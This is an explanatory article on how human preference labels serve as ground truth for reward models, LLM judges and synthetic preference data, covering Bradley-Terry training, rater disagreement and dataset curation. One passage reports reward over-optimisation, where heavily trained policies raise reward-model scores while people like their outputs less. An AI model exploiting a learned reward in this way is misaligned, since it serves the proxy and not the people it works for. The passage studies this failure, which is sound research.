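# Human feedback as ground truth for AI judges and synthetic preferences

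## Human preference labels, judge models and synthetic preferences

A human preference label is a person's recorded judgment of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers of chat assistants collect these labels to train language models on qualities that no test can check, such as the clarity of an explanation. Since 2022, other language models have supplied a growing share of these judgments. A synthetic preference label is one that comes from a model or from the way someone constructed the two responses. A judge model is any model that scores or compares responses.

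Developers ask people to compare answers because most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) considered tasks that a person can recognise when done well but may be unable to demonstrate. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about an hour of human feedback.

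### One preference pair, from prompt to reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a mark showing which response a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that as of its last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and advised the user to check recent sources. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

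The pair doesn't record why the person chose one response over the other. They may have cared about the name, the advice or the fuller sentence. Lambert also points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook, that the chosen response is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard way to turn such pairs into a finished assistant, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers that GPT-3 was trained to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 training prompts. Ranking saves labour because an ordering of four responses yields six pairs and an ordering of nine yields 36. But pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily,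 and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. They therefore kept all the pairs from one prompt in a single training example.

A reward model is a judge model trained to give each response a single number. To build one, developers usually take a language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with one that outputs a single score. The rest of the network already turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers (4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model), and the new layer computes a weighted sum of that list. Training adjusts the weights to give preferred responses higher scores.

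### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Nobody tells the reward model what score a response deserves. The labels contain only choices, so the developers need a formula that connects scores to choices. Nearly all of them use one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. Suppose that, partway through training, the reward model gives GPT-4's answer about South Africa a score of 1.2 and the other answer 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a person will prefer GPT-4's answer. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give about 95%.

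The 69% depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would produce the same probability, so a reward of 1.2 does not by itself show how good a response is. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. A reward difference of 0.8 equals about 139 Elo points.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is:

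loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and training lowers its average over all pairs. In the South African case the loss is −log(0.69), or 0.37. Had the person chosen "Jacob Zuma", it would have been −log(0.31), or 1.17. The push on the score difference is proportional to the probability that the model had given to the other outcome, so the unexpected choice would have moved the scores more than twice as hard (0.69 against 0.31). That is useful when the model is wrong and harmful when the label is. Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption the prediction of 69% becomes 67%, and no prediction can go above 95%, however far apart the scores are.

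The formula also requires that all responses fit on one scale. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert lists such circular preferences, drift over time and sensitivity to framing among the ways real preferences depart from the theory.

### From the reward model to the policy

The policy is the language model that developers train on the preferences. Ouyang and colleagues started with the GPT-3 model they had trained to imitate the contractors' answers, and gave it 31,000 further prompts with no human labels. The policy wrote a response to a prompt, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) changed the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. No person takes part in this loop, so a labeller's verdict on two answers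 about South Africa affects the policy only through the small change it made to the reward model, which then scores answers to questions the labeller never saw.

This is how a limited number of labels can steer a large amount of training, and it is also the weak point. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained several policies against the same reward model with increasing force and asked people to compare the summaries with reference summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training people liked them less, and in the end the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preference. This is over-optimisation. The usual guard is a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

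R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the response, π(y|x) is the response's probability under the current policy, and π₀(y|x) is its probability under the starting model. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, a response that has become ten times as likely loses 0.23, so a score of 1.2 becomes 0.97. The average penalty over the policy's responses is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the policy from the starting model.

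The procedure worked well enough to become standard. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues said they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and made no claim about human values in general. Later methods such as direct preference optimisation still need preference pairs, but they train the policy directly on them instead of using a separate reward model.

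### Reward models and LLM judges

An LLM judge is a language model that gives its verdict in words, often after written reasoning. Developers can prompt an ordinary chat model to do this or train a model for the purpose. An LLM judge typically reads the prompt and both responses together and names the better one, whereas a reward model of the kind described above reads one response at a time and outputs a score. Developers can also use the probability the judge assigns to the answer "A" rather than "B".

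Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) note in *Generative Reward Models* that reversing the Bradley-Terry formula turns that probability, p, back into a difference in reward, log(p / (1 − p)). A judge that gives A a 69% chance of being preferred has in effect scored it 0.8 above B. Either type of judge can therefore be used for the same policy training.

They do make different mistakes, though. In one of Mahan and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Response A is "Dolphin and shark", while Response B names sharks, whales and dolphins. An LLM judge without special training preferred B for its more comprehensive list. After training on preference pairs, the judge picked A because the user had asked for two. Across a larger test set, the untrained judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, matched the recorded preference 52% of the time when it answered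 immediately and 68% when it reasoned first. A conventional reward model reached about 73%. But on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, trained LLM judges did clearly better than conventional reward models.

The test set came from UltraFeedback, which Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* describes as the first prominent synthetic preference dataset. A score of 73% on it measures agreement with another model's labels, but does not show whether people would agree with those labels.

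### Labels from a judge and labels by construction

Synthetic preference labels can come from a judge model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) generated two responses to each of a set of harmful prompts and asked a language model, in a multiple-choice question, which response better satisfied a written principle. They trained a reward model on the answers, mixed with human labels for helpfulness. In UltraFeedback, a model rates several responses, and developers pair the highest-rated one with one that scored lower. The judge's systematic errors, such as a bias toward long answers, pass into the labels.

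A developer can also fix a label by construction, by deliberately making one response worse in a known way. Lambert gives the example prompt "Describe the ocean. Respond in all lowercase." The developer samples one response to the full prompt and another to the prompt without its second sentence, then stores both under the full prompt. A few lines of code can confirm which response follows the instruction, so no judge is needed. The label is nearly certain on the point the developer manipulated, but it carries no information about anything else, and the lowercase response might be the duller description of the ocean.

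Stiennon and colleagues used an early version of this method to test their reward models. They took summaries of personal stories and swapped the roles of the people in them, which made the altered versions worse by design. Their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model picked the original 97% of the time. The same model did much worse on a subtler test, where labellers had made small edits that both improved and shortened a summary. It preferred the improved version 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people. Constructed pairs are an easy way to catch gross errors, but a judge that passes them can still have a bias that shows up only when its choices are compared with people's.

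### Why labelling moved from people to models

Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that a reward model learned from human comparisons could train agents in Atari games and simulated robotics. Contractors made the comparisons by choosing between video clips one or two seconds long. Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language model summaries in 2020, and InstructGPT extended it to general instructions in early 2022. In December 2022, Bai and colleagues replaced the human labels for harmlessness with labels from a model and called the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

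Saving human effort was a goal from the beginning. Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model because having a person score everything an agent did would have been far too expensive, and their method needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released still took thousands of hours to label, and doubling the training data raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1%. As of 2026, Lambert puts the price of a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and that of a label from a strong model at less than a cent. At those prices, 64,832 labels would cost about $65,000 or more from people and under $650 from a model.

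Human labels are also slow to arrive. Lambert describes a typical small contract, worth about $500,000, in which the supplier delivers weekly batches over six weeks and the customer throws away much of the early work. If the developer then changes the objective, collection has to start again. Avoiding this was one of Bai and colleagues' motives for using written principles, which a developer can edit before rerunning the labelling.

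Preference comparisons are most useful to developers when the responses come from their current model or a closely related one, so each new model reduces the value of the human labels already collected. A judge model can label the new model's responses as soon as they are generated.

Synthetic preferences are useful only if the models producing them judge well. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert says synthetic data did not work for this kind of training until models as capable as GPT-4 arrived. This is slightly overstated, since Bai and colleagues had already made it work in 2022, though only for harmlessness. His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while synthetic labels have low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but does not remove a bias they all share. The rule is a practitioner's summary, not a measurement, and Lambert himself lists biases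 in human labels too, such as a preference for flattery and long answers. But it helps explain why leading AI companies still pay for human preference data and treat it as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies often find synthetic labels about as good.

Those who think people are still necessary say human labels have three uses. The first is to train the model that a judge starts from. Bai and colleagues' method used no human labels for harmlessness, but it began with a model already trained on human labels to be helpful. The second is to check that synthetic labels match what people prefer, as the same researchers did by having crowdworkers compare the finished assistants. The third is to supply the correct answers in the benchmarks developers use to compare judges, which Lambert says people must still create.

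## What counts as ground truth for a preference

Ground truth is the answer that a developer treats as correct when training or testing a model. For a preference, it can be a checkable fact, an expert's verdict, the majority view of a panel, or one person's stable preference. A label can be right by one of these standards and wrong by another, so a judge model's accuracy score means little unless the developer says which standard was used.

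### Four meanings of a correct label

The question about the South African president has a checkable answer. If the person had chosen "Jacob Zuma", the label would have been wrong, even if a thousand other people had made the same choice. Lambert puts a pair of maths solutions, one correct and one incorrect, in the same class. He reserves preferences for questions with no right answer, such as which of two models wrote the better short poem about an optimistic goldfish.

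*Play Favorites* (2025), a study of LLM judges that favour their own answers, used expert labels as the ground truth for checking its human raters. Three trained raters scored every response, and a separate team with more expertise labelled a random sample of 210. The three raters all gave the same score 81% of the time, but if they all passed a response that the expert team had marked down, all three would count as wrong. The expert label would also be wrong if the team had misapplied its own guidelines.

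*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a prompt about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, which neither facts nor expertise can settle. One response is 356 words long and another is 53. Suppose three of four raters prefer the short one. A label in favour of the long one would misstate the panel's majority preference. The fourth rater, who likes detail, has still made no mistake, and four other people might have preferred the long response.

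*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare two answers to questions they had earlier put to ChatGPT, one that drew on personal details and one that did not. Only the user can say which answer they would rather receive, so the label isn't wrong just because other people disagree with it. It is wrong if the user made a slip or chose on a passing mood, and asking the user again is the way to test for that. Ten participants repeated their comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%.

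### Agreement between raters and the ceiling it sets

Inter-annotator agreement is how often people who label the same item give the same label. It limits the score that any judge can reach against human labels. Suppose each rater independently reports the panel's majority view with probability q. Two raters agree when both report that view or both depart from it:

agreement between two raters = q² + (1 − q)²

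If raters choosing between two responses each independently pick the majority view 85% of the time, two raters agree 74.5% of the time. A perfect judge, which always gives the majority view, matches a single rater 85% of the time, and its remaining "errors" are cases where the rater departed from the majority. A judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with one another.

If each rater independently picks the majority view with probability q = 0.85, a vote of three raters recovers it with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), or about 94%, and a vote of five recovers it about 97% of the time. Single labels also make judges look more alike than they are. A judge that gives the majority view 95% of the time would match 81.5% of single labels, and one that gives it 90% of the time would match 78%, so a real gap of 5 points shrinks to 3.5.

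The formula can also be used in reverse, starting from an agreement rate. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites 63% agreement between researchers and raters on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of comparisons. If the two groups were equally reliable, even a perfect judge would match at most about 76% of the single labels.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found a similar pattern in 14 replicated text-labelling studies. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance matches. In the seven tasks where people were more consistent, their agreement averaged 0.61, and all but the oldest model agreed with them at 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, human agreement was only 0.28, and the same models agreed with people at 0.29 to 0.44. These tasks asked people to identify concepts in texts, not to state preferences, but they show that a judge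 may score low because the human labels are inconsistent.

The calculation assumes that raters err independently. If they all favour long answers, they will agree more often without being any better at recognising quality. It also assumes that most people prefer one of the two answers. When the population splits evenly, every judge matches a random rater half the time, however good it is. Three raters who must choose will still produce a majority on every such pair, and in a quarter of cases they will be unanimous. For these pairs it makes more sense to compare judges with the spread of votes than with a single gold label.

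### Why raters choose different sides

Raters often disagree about which of two responses is better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined two preference datasets with several raters per pair, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They set aside cases in which raters reported only ties or slight preferences. Raters still preferred opposite responses in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

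The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find out why, allowing more than one cause for each. Length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Formatting and ambiguous prompts each contributed to between 20% and 32%. Factual errors or broken output contributed to only 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. One ambiguous prompt read, "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One model described itself as a robust database server, while the other printed a command prompt. Both responses were reasonable. The percentages are rough, because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, but they don't support the idea that most disagreement is carelessness.

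*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, separates random variation, such as misclicks, from systematic variation, such as a rater's lasting preference for short answers. A model can learn such a preference.

Developers often discard disagreement between annotators by keeping only the majority vote. A 3–1 vote and a 4–0 vote then produce the same training pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that reward models trained this way predicted about as large a difference in reward on contested pairs as on agreed ones. Training on every individual vote did not solve the problem. A reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each response was better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones. LLM judges also picked clear winners where people had split, and so penalised models that asked for clarification of an ambiguous prompt.

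### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

So far we have assumed that each rater has a preference to report. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), disputes this. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training procedure behind InstructGPT. The paper argues that developers should find out whether the responses they collect are preferences before debating how to combine them.

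In 1964 Converse reported that people who answered the same political survey questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes. Psychologists later described constructed preferences, which people form when asked, using whatever comes to mind. For example, people choose differently when they are told of a "90% survival rate" than when they are told of a "10% mortality rate", though the two mean the same thing.

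Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four types. The table gives an example of each from PRISM, where people score model responses on a 100-point scale. In each example, one person scores the same model response on different occasions.

| Type | What lies behind the score | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real opinion | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
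| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Ask more carefully and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Inattention or confusion about the task | A response that merely repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | A model agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection is a good person: 63 and 85 | Train on it and preserve real disagreement |

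To tell the types apart, they propose asking raters again under slightly different conditions. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it, swap the order of the two responses, or compare a rater's answers to several questions about the same value. Consistency over time is the share of repeated items on which the rater gives the same answer or, on a 100-point scale, a score within 15 points of the original. Low consistency over time suggests a non-attitude, sensitivity to wording suggests a constructed preference, and order effects suggest that the rater is taking shortcuts.

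Asking people the same question repeatedly doesn't show whether they interpret it the same way. One person may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will give consistent answers, and they will seem to disagree about the response when they are answering different questions. Interviews or statistical comparisons between groups can reveal this.

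As a basic check of each rater's consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of the rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. For a project with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add only $250 to a bill of $5,000.

### The tests on PRISM and PluriHarms

In PRISM, the researchers looked for cases where a person had given scores at least 15 points apart to identical responses from the same model to the same prompt. They found 44 cases and judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 to be constructed preferences, 4 to be measurement artifacts and 1 to be a genuine preference. Because they selected only inconsistent scores, these proportions cannot show how common non-attitudes are among all labels.

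The sorting also depends partly on the definitions. The researchers classed all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference anyone might hold about such content. But PRISM raters score responses within conversations, and a cheerful greeting may be more welcome in some contexts than in others. The paper's estimates of how often PRISM raters are inconsistent range from about 20% of similar pairs in the main text to about 55% of a larger pool in an appendix.

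The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 people rated 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings on seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged three of the pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. For these three, the two ratings differed by no more than 15 points in 71% of comparisons, but by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise reactor power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

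In each of the other four pairs, one prompt was supposed to be more harmful. People got the order clearly wrong in 8% of comparisons. One person rated a story about children tormenting a cat at 100 and a more graphic version at 6. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse, and seven pairs is a small sample. Wording also mattered much less on some subjects than others. Large differences appeared in 24% of comparisons on the reactor prompts but only 5% on two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs.

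The paper's best-known result is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by about 13 points. To get there, the researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected in a random selection of the same person's ratings:

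inconsistency ratio = variance within a theme / expected variance in a random set of the same size

A ratio well below 1 means a person treats prompts on the same theme alike. The researchers then drew groups of five raters, took majority votes on whether each prompt scored above 50, and compared the results across different pools of raters.

The detailed results are weaker than the headline figures. The 13 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. According to an appendix, the classifications of 17 of 150 prompts (11%) flipped when the researchers used only consistent raters, and another 11 flipped when they used only inconsistent raters. The headline figure may come from adding the two, which gives 28, or 18.7%.

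The ratio may also be a poor measure of reliability, because PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts ranging from benign to dangerous. A careful rater who separates a harmless privacy question from a threatening one will show high variance within that theme, while someone who marks every privacy question as harmful will look consistent. This could partly explain why consistent raters judged prompts more harmful overall (a correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and mean harm ratings). Filtering raters by this ratio might remove unreliable answers, but it might also leave a stricter panel. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

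### Clear differences and choices made 75% of the time

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Studies of simpler judgments support this. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 model responses, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two responses were, then showed them some pairs again much later in reverse order. Every second rating was within one point of the first on a five-point scale. Judging similarity is easier than choosing a favourite, but the result shows that people don't answer at random just because they are labelling text.

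People are also more likely to repeat a clear preference than a slight one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called one answer "much better" chose the same answer again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better". *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rewording the instructions modestly lowers agreement between raters, by about 0.07 to 0.09 on kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. This effect is much smaller than the 100-point swing on the reactor prompts.

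An experiment by Wu seems to point the other way. Fifty people chose between pairs of responses and then explained their choices. On some trials, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One person had chosen an account of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the swapped-in response as specific and accurate although it contained factual errors.

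This shows that people can defend a choice they did not make, so written explanations are weak evidence that a label is sound. It does not show that the original choice was arbitrary. Participants saw only one response on the explanation page, and some gave reasons that fitted their real choice without reporting the swap. Wu did not ask them to choose again, which would have tested stability more directly.

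Even an unstable choice can be informative. Economists use random-utility models, in which each choice depends partly on how much a person values the options and partly on chance. The Bradley-Terry formula is one such model. If someone chooses A over B 75% of the time, the formula puts A's reward about 1.1 above B's. If asked twice, the same person would give the same answer only 62.5% of the time. Under such a model, the 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would be expected from people who choose one response about 80% of the time.

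The correct answer for a judge is then a probability. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, score predictions by the squared difference from the recorded choice, coded as 1 or 0. If the true probability of choosing A is 75%, a judge that predicts 75% has an average loss of 0.1875. A judge that always predicts 100% has an average loss of 0.25, as does one that always predicts 50%.

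Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on a 75% choice can be defensible, but they object that the percentage alone does not show what produced it. Someone who always picks the response on the left will choose A 75% of the time if A appears there in three trials out of four. Randomising the order would expose this bias, but fitting a more elaborate noise model to the same labels would not.

It also matters which labels are unreliable. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing 30% of the labels. The models kept most of what they had learned when the reversed labels were on the pairs with the clearest difference in reward, but the training signal almost disappeared when they were on the closest pairs. People are also most likely to change their minds about the closest pairs.

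### Whose preferences the labels record

Even perfectly stable labels describe only the people who gave them. *PluriHarms* found that education and experience of toxic content helped explain who disagreed about harm. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits hardly predicted who labeled inconsistently. A developer can therefore change the labels by recruiting different people, but cannot easily use demographics to screen out unreliable annotators.

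The largest comparison, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday prompts and chose between responses that the researchers had selected to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within every country, so recruiting a few people from each would not have captured that variation.

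The 21 language models in the study were much more alike. Their answers in English matched only 41% of people's preference scores, and nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. This similarity also affects the labels, because raters can choose only between the responses they are shown. Someone who is grieving might want an answer that draws on their faith. If the model offers two secular answers, the label records only which one they disliked less.

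Sampling more answers from the same model does little to broaden the range of values they represent. On average, only 15% of sets of four ordinary samples included a response with traditional values. When the researchers asked a model to write four responses representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. They used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of more than 233,000 comparisons. The survey probably overstates how often people would disagree about a routine request, because its prompts and responses were chosen to bring out differences in values. It is still good evidence that a panel's majority depends on what the panel saw as well as who was on it.

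When human labels are scarce, developers also have to decide whose to buy. Ding and colleagues consider a case in which a model predicts each person's preferences and human labels replace some of the predictions. Choosing the labels that most improve average accuracy can leave some people badly represented. Their method therefore gives each possible label a value of approximately:

expected reduction in error × priority of the person × (current accuracy + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

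Accuracy here runs from 0 to 1, and a lower ρ favours people the model represents poorly. With ρ = −5, the same improvement counts about 2.5 times as much for someone at 0.7 accuracy as for someone at 0.9. In the training experiments, human labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap between training entirely on model predictions and training entirely on the correct labels. But the people in those experiments were fictional personas with synthetic preferences, so the result shows that the allocation works in simulation. The developer also chooses the priority term, and collecting more labels cannot establish whether that choice is fair.

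## How human labels are used to start a judge model

Developers use human labels to start a judge model in three ways. They can train a reward model directly on many human-labelled pairs. They can ask people to label a small seed set, then use it to guide LLMs that label the rest. Or they can use a few human labels to improve the judge's prompt or the rules it applies, without changing its weights. Some methods, such as Self-Taught Evaluators, use no new human preference labels.

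### Training a reward model on human labels

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a project at NVIDIA, collected two responses to each of 10,681 prompts. Most of the prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share. About 1,000 people in the United States rated the responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. When the two responses to a prompt have different ratings on one of these qualities, the difference implies a preference, even though the raters did not choose between them directly.

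The reward model outputs five numbers, one for each quality, and a developer combines them in a weighted sum. Predicting verbosity separately from helpfulness helps reduce length bias, because the model is less likely to conflate the two.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a public set of response pairs with known answers. The same model scored 73.9% when trained on HH-RLHF, which has at least ten times as many pairs. NVIDIA's own 340-billion-parameter model scored 92.0% after training on HelpSteer2. Careful labelling may not explain the whole difference between the datasets, since HelpSteer2 also had responses from newer models and five ratings instead of one choice. But the results show that ten thousand pairs can be enough to train a competitive reward model if the underlying language model is strong.

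The raters who labelled those ten thousand pairs at first agreed poorly on helpfulness, with a weighted kappa of 0.465. The team raised this to 0.706 by clarifying its guidelines, removing raters who often disagreed with others and having people review every annotation at least twice. A final filter brought it to 0.791. By then the team and its supplier had thrown away about half of all the annotations.

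Part of this improvement comes from how the team selected ratings. If the first three raters gave a response 4, 3 and 0, the team asked two more. If those two gave it 4 and 1, the team kept the three closest ratings (4, 4 and 3) and dropped the 0 and 1. The response then looks uncontroversial, although two of the five raters thought it was bad. Like a majority vote, this filter hides real differences in taste as well as mistakes.

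NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company used about 20,000 human-annotated items to turn its base model into an assistant. It used half to teach the model to answer by example and the other half, the HelpSteer2 pairs, to train a reward model. The reward model then helped to filter and rank synthetic data, which made up over 98% of the data in this phase.

A small number of new human labels can depend on a large number of older ones. The 20,000 figure covers only what people annotated for this model, but NVIDIA also used other models that were themselves built with human work. Mixtral, a chat model from another company, wrote many of the synthetic prompts. An in-house model trained on HH-RLHF and another human dataset wrote the assistant's earlier turns in HelpSteer2's longer conversations.

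### When more human labels made a judge worse

NVIDIA's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, was about four times as large. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected its 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. Three to five people judged each pair. They were allowed to search the internet but not to use LLMs.

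Training on all the data gave a worse reward model than training on part of it. The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks of response pairs. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can ignore style, and JudgeBench tests whether it can recognise correct answers to hard questions.

| Training data | Pairs collected | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (general, science and code) | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
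| Other languages | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| Both together | 40,476 | 78.5% | 68.9% |

The English and multilingual labels seem to have led the two reward models to treat length differently. Both models chose the better response about 85% of the time when both responses were concise. When the researchers replaced the bad response with a wordy version, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8%, but the multilingual model's fell only to 78.3%. Different suppliers had recruited the two groups of raters, and the English raters gave stronger judgments. A model that gives each response a single score has to average over such differences. A judge that wrote a critique before scoring handled them better, and its JudgeBench results were best when it was trained on all the data.

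When the researchers used each reward model to train a policy, the English one raised the policy's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 62.4 to 87.0. The multilingual one raised it only to 69.8, so it would be wrong to conclude that the multilingual labels were better. Some of this gap may come from bias in the LLM that grades Arena Hard.

### A seed set that guides the labelling of 26 million pairs

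Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used human labels to clean up a much larger collection of 40 million preference pairs, which they gathered from more than 40 public sources. Nearly all the pairs contained text written by LLMs. Every pair already had a label, so the task was to find out which labels to trust.

The process started with 80,000 pairs from an earlier Skywork dataset. For each pair, LLMs wrote a short description of the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer needed, and how to judge it. For the question about the South African president, the description might be that the task is finding information, the choice is objective, and the judge should check who held office when the user asked.

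People then checked some of the pairs, corrected the descriptions and decided which response was better. These pairs became the gold set, and other pairs labelled by LLMs became the silver set. The researchers trained the reward model on the silver set and used the gold set to choose the best version and find its mistakes.

They repeated this process for eight rounds. Each round had three steps:

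1. They trained a reward model on the silver set and kept the version that agreed most often with the gold set.
2. They looked for gold pairs that this model got wrong or was unsure about, and retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool.
3. They asked several LLMs to label the retrieved pairs. Each prompt contained up to eight similar pairs with their human labels as examples.

Each LLM in the third step answered several times, and the researchers combined the answers within each model and then across models. They also randomised the order of the two responses. New human labels went into the gold set and new LLM labels into the silver set.

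The number of pairs to retrieve depended on how badly the reward model had done. If p is the probability it gave to the response that people preferred, the number k was:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

The researchers therefore added eight similar pairs for each gold pair that the model got wrong, three for each one it got right with a probability of 69%, and one for each it got right at 95%. To find similar pairs, they turned each prompt and description into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. If the reward model kept choosing confident answers with wrong dates, for example, the next batch would contain more questions of that kind.

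The eight rounds produced about a million pairs. The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions without new human labels. The researchers kept a pair's existing label if the best reward model gave the recorded choice a probability above 50%. Otherwise, they sent the pair to the LLMs, again with human-labelled examples in the prompt. They also trained a separate reward model on the human-checked pairs alone, and accepted an existing label if it matched the judgment of that model and of either the LLMs or the best reward model. About 5 million pairs passed this test without further labelling.

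The researchers ended up with 26 million curated pairs and 14 million discarded ones. The human labels still influenced the second stage, through the examples in the prompts and the reward model trained on those labels. To check the filter, people judged a sample of its decisions and agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of the labels it reversed. When the researchers filtered with two older Skywork reward models instead, the figures were 71% and 60%.

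An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%. In a preliminary run, training on about 290,000 curated pairs was enough to beat that 70-billion-parameter model, whereas adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the seed data had produced no gain.

### How much the human labels added

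The researchers tested the parts of this process separately, but only in the first round, because rerunning everything would have taken too long. They started with a reward model trained on filtered seed data, added pairs curated in different ways, and measured the average benchmark score. Curation by LLMs alone added 0.1 points, which the researchers acknowledge may be due to chance. Human curation raised the score by 2.3 points over the seed model. Putting retrieved human examples into the LLMs' prompts added 0.9 points compared with LLM labelling without them. These gains have different baselines, so they can't be added together.

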